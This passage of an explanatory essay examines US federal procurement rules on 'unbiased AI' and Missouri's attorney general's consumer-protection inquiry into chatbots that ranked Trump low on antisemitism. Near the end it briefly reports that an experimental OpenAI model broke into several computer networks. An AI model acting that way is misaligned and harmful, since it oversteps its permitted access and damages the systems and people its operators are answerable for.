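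Retaliating against a contractor for its speech raises a different problem. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler said that a county had ended his contract because he criticized its officials. The Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, but that courts must weigh this protection against the government's legitimate interests as a buyer. It left open whether companies bidding for new contracts have the same protection if they have no existing relationship with the government.

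The Brennan Center worries that an answer that offends the administration could go viral, and that officials could then threaten the AI company's contracts until it changes the model. It notes that Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts after falling out with Musk, then backed down. The AI company might win in court, but the Brennan Center thinks the risk of a long lawsuit may be enough to make it comply.

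Critics can also cite the administration's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology. The order followed a dispute in which the Pentagon demanded to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. The dispute concerned limits on use, not political bias. A federal court in California found one designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk to be unconstitutional retaliation, while a federal appeals court upheld another, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

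### From principles to contract terms

The rules that agencies have written since the signing are the best test of the charge that the order is too vague to apply. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restated both principles on December 11, 2025, but dropped the words "such as DEI". He kept the exception for judgments that a user prompts or can readily find. His memo, M-26-04, contains no test of neutrality and no passing score. Instead, it lists what an agency must request from a vendor:

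- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes such things as training, risks and test results
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask about system prompts, the results of bias tests, or changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. Vought also lets agencies adjust for how a model will be used. He notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. Agencies need only draw on the guidance "where practicable" for image generators, the kind of product that caused the Gemini affair. The memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) wrote in Lawfare that the memo was too weak because vendors can evaluate themselves and existing contracts get little scrutiny.

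Anthropic makes a good test case because Rufo cites its constitution as proof of bias. Suppose an agency buys Claude and an official decides that some value in the constitution is an ideological judgment. The neutrality principle forbids encoding such a judgment on purpose, and a value in Anthropic's own constitution is almost certainly deliberate. But the exception applies if users can readily find the judgment, and Anthropic has published it. The order also lets vendors comply by disclosing specifications and evaluations, and a constitution is close to a specification. If the agency also wants bias tests, Anthropic has published one that almost exactly matches Vought's example, "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". So Anthropic would probably comply, partly because it wrote down its values in the document Rufo criticizes.

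Disclosure has limits. An employee who uses Claude inside another company's software may never learn that the constitution exists, so an agency could reasonably demand a link or a notice. Disclosure also excuses only encoded judgments, so the constitution would not be a defense if Claude distorted a fact about race.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government and writes standard contract terms, began with harsher wording. Its March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, named DEI again and banned intentionally encoded judgments, with no exception for disclosure. Under that draft, publishing a constitution could only have hurt Anthropic. GSA also reserved the right to test models with its own benchmarks without having to reveal them, and claimed a license for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the Pentagon's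 demand to Anthropic.

A revised draft in June dropped the DEI language and the broad license but made the duty of neutrality stricter. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) pointed out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, not just make "commercial efforts" to ensure it. GSA would reveal its benchmarks only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor.

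Vendors replied that they could not build to this standard. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too unclear to turn into technical measures, and that secret benchmarks would leave companies guessing. It also saw a contradiction in requiring contractors to reduce bias while discouraging them from filtering answers. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported a similar complaint from a coalition of contractors, who said they cannot guarantee the neutrality of models they don't control. These companies would prefer lighter terms anyway, but GSA had not given them a usable definition.

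GSA then gave way on most of this. The final clause became mandatory on October 19, 2026 (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). It requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions with accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". It also drops the word "historical" before "accuracy", which the order's drafters presumably chose in response to the Gemini pictures. If GSA terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's bill for decommissioning cannot exceed 25% of the affected order. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service and that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording may change again.

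The clause is still vague in places. GSA can suspend a model at any time and can test it for "unsolicited ideological content". Contractors must provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, reacted to the changes with "Hallelujah" and said they reflect "how unworkable this requirement is" (Will, 2026). Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, didn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant and feared that officials could apply it to whatever they dislike. CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries agreed that an administration could still stretch the clause, but saw less opportunity for "political weaponization" than in the drafts.

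"Unsolicited," in its ordinary sense, is a sensible limit. It would cover a model that quietly adds diversity when a user requests a Founding Father, but not an essay on systemic racism that a user asked for. This limit fits the conservatives' best examples better than the order's list of forbidden concepts does.

The Pentagon has kept more of the original language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that John Tenaglia, who heads the department's contracting policy, called compliance with the order mandatory in a memo of October 20, 2026. Tenaglia supplied templates for writing both principles into contracts and enforcing them, and each part of the department can adapt the templates to the risk of a purchase. If a company sells the same model through GSA and to the Pentagon, only its Pentagon contract may explicitly require ideological neutrality.

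The parts of the order that survive are mostly the less controversial ones: reasonable efforts at accuracy, documents about how a model works, and the government's right to test it. Neither OMB's memo nor GSA's final clause includes the attack on DEI that Rufo celebrated. The order, the memo and the Pentagon's templates still require neutrality, but an official who wants to enforce it has to decide what it means.

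## How did Missouri's attorney general pursue the same complaint?

A purchasing rule binds only companies that sell to the government, and its effect on the public's chatbots is indirect. Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, challenged those chatbots more directly. On July 9, 2025, two weeks before Trump signed the order, he wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, warning that their chatbots' answers about Trump might violate the state's consumer-protection law.

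### One question, six chatbots

Bailey's main evidence came from MRC Free Speech America, the conservative project that later disputed OpenAI's figures on bias. On June 23 its researchers asked six chatbots to rank the five most recent presidents from best to worst by their record on antisemitism.

| Chatbot | Where it ranked Trump | Did Bailey write to its maker? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | Last | Yes |
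| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Last | Yes |
| Meta AI | Last | Yes |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Declined to answer | Yes |
| Grok (xAI) | First | No |
| DeepSeek | First | No |

Answers from Gemini and ChatGPT were critical of Trump's response to the far right. Gemini's answer cited his remark about "very fine people on both sides" after the 2017 rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, where white supremacists had marched. The MRC calls this use of the quote a hoax because Trump went on to say that neo-Nazis "should be condemned totally". Grok's answer included both the "very fine people" remark and the condemnation.

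Meta AI's answer was the worst of the three. It ranked Joe Biden first, although the response stated that its search results contained "no direct information" on his stance. It ranked Trump last partly because he had threatened Harvard's tax-exempt status over alleged antisemitism, which is an odd reason for a low ranking on this question.

The MRC's published method was a single prompt, run on one day without repeats. The result shows that three products gave a particular answer, but not how often they would give it or whether they would treat other politicians the same way.

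Bailey's office then misreported Copilot's result. Its press release, the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, accuses four chatbots of "deeply misleading answers" but names only three that ranked Trump last. In its letter to Microsoft complaining of factual distortion, the office of the Missouri Attorney General (2025) wrote that three chatbots, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", had rated Trump "dead last". But the letter's first footnote links to the MRC's article, which reports, as the Washington Examiner had, that Copilot would not answer.

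### The legal theory

The Missouri Merchandising Practices Act bans deception and misrepresentation in selling or advertising goods and services. Bailey argued that the companies present their chatbots as neutral sources of fact but that the answers are slanted, so Missourians who pay for the products aren't getting what the companies promised. On this theory, a company may sell a slanted chatbot as long as it doesn't advertise it as neutral. The order's exception for judgments that users can readily find has much the same effect.

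Montana tried this before Bailey did. In February 2024, a week after Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people, the Montana Department of Justice (2024) wrote to Google that the company's conduct over Gemini appeared to implicate the state's consumer-protection and human rights laws.

Bailey also invoked Section 230, the 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. His letter to Microsoft described this protection as a "safe harbor" for "neutral publishers", which a biased chatbot might forfeit. Brown (2025) pointed out in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, that Section 230 has no such condition. The argument in the press release is better. It holds that the law protects companies that host other people's content, whereas a chatbot's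 maker produces the content itself. Brown accepts that distinction, but losing immunity would only remove a defense, and someone would still need to show that the chatbot's answer broke some other law. Bailey's deception claim doesn't depend on Section 230, because it concerns what the companies say about their own products.

The letter to Microsoft asked for "voluntary compliance" with four requests, and told the company to get in touch if it needed more than 30 days:

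- Has the company ever had a policy or practice of designing or coaching its algorithms to disfavor people over their politics, or to have a "disparate effect" on them?
- Does it have reason to believe that its algorithms do this in practice?
- It should provide all documents about suppressing, down-ranking or otherwise obscuring any input to produce "a deliberately curated response".
- It should provide all documents and communications that explain why the chatbot ranked Trump unfavorably, including any decision to treat him differently from other politicians or to put "certain narratives" about the nation's founding ahead of historical fact.

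Developers routinely filter and weight their training text, and Robertson observed in The Verge that the third request could cover nearly every document about how a company trains its models. Microsoft could not answer the fourth request as written because Copilot hadn't ranked anyone.

The first two questions go further than the order's ban on intentionally encoded judgments, because a model can have a disparate effect that nobody intended. Any company whose own tests had found a left lean would have to answer yes to the second question. Progressive officials often use the idea of disparate effect too. Singer, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use*, noted that a day after Bailey's letters, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender. The state's Democratic attorney general had alleged that the lender's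 automated underwriting had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. Both parties can use consumer-protection law, and that should worry anyone who supports only one party's use of it.

### Is a ranking a fact?

Bailey treated Trump's record as settling the question. Trump had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and brokered the Abraham Accords, in which several Arab states established relations with Israel. Bailey also cited Trump's Jewish family members and his military and economic support for Israel. The MRC added that the Anti-Defamation League counted 2,026 antisemitic incidents in 2020 and 9,354 in 2024, under Biden. Much of that rise followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, so it is weak evidence about Biden's record.

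Someone could accept every item on Bailey's list and still rank Trump last. When the Jewish Telegraphic Agency repeated the question, ChatGPT cited Trump's dinner with the antisemite Nick Fuentes, his use of the slur "shylock", and his accusation that Jews who vote for Democrats are disloyal (*Missouri’s top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*). Bailey's examples are mostly about policy toward Israel, while ChatGPT's are about what Trump said and whom he met, and the prompt didn't specify which should count for more. Brown concludes that no honest judge would find an objective answer to a "best president" question, and that seems right.

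Bailey's case is stronger on false advertising than on antisemitism. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, and paying customers have a fair complaint if a company promises balance while its own tests show a consistent slant. *Show us the code* (2025), a sympathetic commentary in American Thinker, presents the inquiry as a demand for transparency from "unaccountable algorithmic gatekeepers".

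Bailey's letter to Microsoft quotes no advertisements. His office also claimed, without giving an example, that Gemini had produced "barely concealed radical rhetoric" about the founding fathers. To win a deception case, he would have needed to show that a company made customers a specific promise and that its product didn't meet it. A vague promise to be helpful or objective might not be enough, because courts often treat such language as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on.

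### Official pressure on speech

Casey Newton argued in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that the inquiry was itself an attempt at censorship. He relied on *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association alleged that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its gun advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim go ahead, holding that officials may not threaten enforcement to punish or suppress speech. Genevieve Lakier, a First Amendment scholar at the University of Chicago, told Newton that Bailey's power to enforce consumer law didn't entitle him to threaten an investigation to change how companies' products rank Trump. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous".

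Bailey's defenders reply that he asked for voluntary answers, and that a state can't find out whether a company is deceiving people without asking questions. They also point out that courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does.

These replies would work well for a narrow letter about advertising claims, but they work less well for Bailey's letter, which demands the reasons for one unfavorable answer about one politician. Bailey also said he had to "push back against this new wave of censorship targeted at our President", and he didn't write to xAI, although Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" that same week.

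Courts had already examined Bailey's motives in a similar dispute. After the liberal watchdog Media Matters reported that X was showing major brands' ads next to pro-Nazi posts, Bailey investigated it under the same Missouri law. He issued a civil investigative demand, a legally binding request for documents, and sued to enforce it. He also asked a state court to impose a civil penalty, according to Techdirt's *Judge Blocks Missouri AG’s Elon-Inspired Censorial Vindictive ‘Investigation’ Into Media Matters*. Federal judge Amit Mehta blocked the demand in August 2024. In passages quoted by Media Matters, Mehta treated Bailey's public statements as "direct evidence of retaliatory intent" and found that retaliation was probably his "true motive". Bailey later dropped the investigation, and his office told the court it had found no evidence of a violation, according to MediaPost's *Missouri AG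 Drops Investigation Of Media Matters*.

That experience may explain why the chatbot letters were voluntary, though Bailey was still making binding demands. Twelve days earlier, he had announced a binding demand to Google and Meta over their treatment of firearms content, in the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Issues A Demand Letter To Google And Meta* (2025).

A chatbot maker could now fight a binding demand more easily. In April 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centers that New Jersey had subpoenaed for its donor lists. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) reported that federal courts may now review whether a state subpoena chills protected speech before the state enforces it. The law firm King & Spalding thinks the ruling also helps companies that receive civil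 investigative demands (*The Supreme Court Just Gave Subpoena Targets More Options*). A developer's training records are not much like a donor list, so it is unclear how far the ruling would protect them.

### Missouri v. Biden and the Jordan letters

Bailey presented the inquiry as a continuation of *Missouri v. Biden*, and his critics cited the same case against him. Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022, alleging that Biden administration officials had pressured social media companies into removing posts about COVID-19, elections and other subjects. A federal district judge, Terry Doughty, largely agreed with the states. The Supreme Court threw out his order in 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the officials' actions caused them harm that a court could remedy. The Court didn't decide whether the pressure was unconstitutional.

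The states and the Trump administration settled the case in March 2026, and Doughty approved the settlement. The Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* sets out the terms. The surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency may not threaten five social networks with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, "including through altering their algorithms". Officials may still say that a post is wrong, as long as they don't attach a threat. The settlement lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs, and the Brownstone Institute dismissed its concessions as "decorative", according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

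The settlement's distinction between criticism and threats is a fair test of Bailey's letters, although the settlement does not bind Missouri or any official dealing with chatbots. Bailey was free to say that ChatGPT had Trump's record wrong, but he also told the companies that their conduct fell within his enforcement powers and that they might lose their federal immunity because of it. In the Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, his successor, Catherine Hanaway, announced the settlement and promised that Missouri "will not allow politicians to police speech". That principle is hard to apply to Biden's officials without also applying it to Bailey.

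The Biden officials wanted companies to remove other people's posts, and those people struggled to prove who had caused the removal. A company that sued Bailey wouldn't have that difficulty, because his letters concerned the output of its own products.

Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, pursued a complaint closer to the original lawsuit. On March 13, 2025, he asked 16 technology companies whether the Biden administration had pressured them to censor AI. He requested five years of communications about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. Engadget and Platformer call these requests subpoenas, but the committee's own index, *Letters*, lists them as requests for information and labels other items as subpoenas. Jordan did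 subpoena OpenAI that November, but over foreign governments' speech rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025).

Newton calls the Jordan and Bailey complaints logically opposite, since Jordan objected that officials had pushed companies to restrict their models and Bailey objected that the companies hadn't restrained theirs enough. A conservative could reconcile them by arguing that Biden-era pressure created the slant Bailey wanted removed. Jordan's requests could produce evidence for that, such as emails from officials. But undoing that pressure's influence on a model doesn't require another government to supervise its answers.

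### What became of the inquiry

The chatbot letters seem to have led to no public lawsuit, settlement or finding. There is no public record of the companies' replies, though they may have answered privately. Bailey resigned in September 2025 to join the FBI's leadership. *Former Missouri Attorney General Quietly Withdraws First of Its Kind Content Moderation* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) reported that just before he left, he withdrew a proposed rule that would have stopped social media companies from making users rely solely on in-house content moderation.

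Hanaway has since taken an interest in AI, but over safety. Missouri's was one of the 15 state attorneys general (2026) who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 after one of its experimental models broke into several computer networks. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that other states announced or filed consumer-protection suits against OpenAI that October, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children or that the company had misled people about its safety. The claims about misleading statements resemble Bailey's theory, but a court can check a promise of safety against what happened to users much more easily than it can check a ranking of presidents.

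### Purchasing and consumer protection compared

The order covers only the models that federal agencies buy, and the worst direct penalty is that the vendor loses the contract and pays to take the system out of service. Missouri's law covers anything a company sells or advertises to Missourians, so a company can avoid it only by leaving the Missouri market. A court can forbid a deceptive practice, order refunds and impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The penalties could add up to a very large sum if each misleading sale counted as a separate violation.

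Bailey's letters imposed none of these penalties, but an inquiry burdens a company even if it never reaches court. Douek told Newton that officials often aren't trying to win, because they can use embarrassing internal messages to shame a company into changing its policies. She also expected companies to appease officials instead of fighting them, even where the law favored the companies.

The order's stated hesitation to regulate private AI applies only to the federal government, so states are legally free to act. But the reason for hesitating, that officials shouldn't decide what a private chatbot tells its users, applies equally to state officials. Someone who accepts that reason can't consistently support a demand that companies explain why their chatbots ranked a president last. They can still support a state that sues over a specific false promise, because fraud law applies to every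 product and a company can comply by correcting its advertising.
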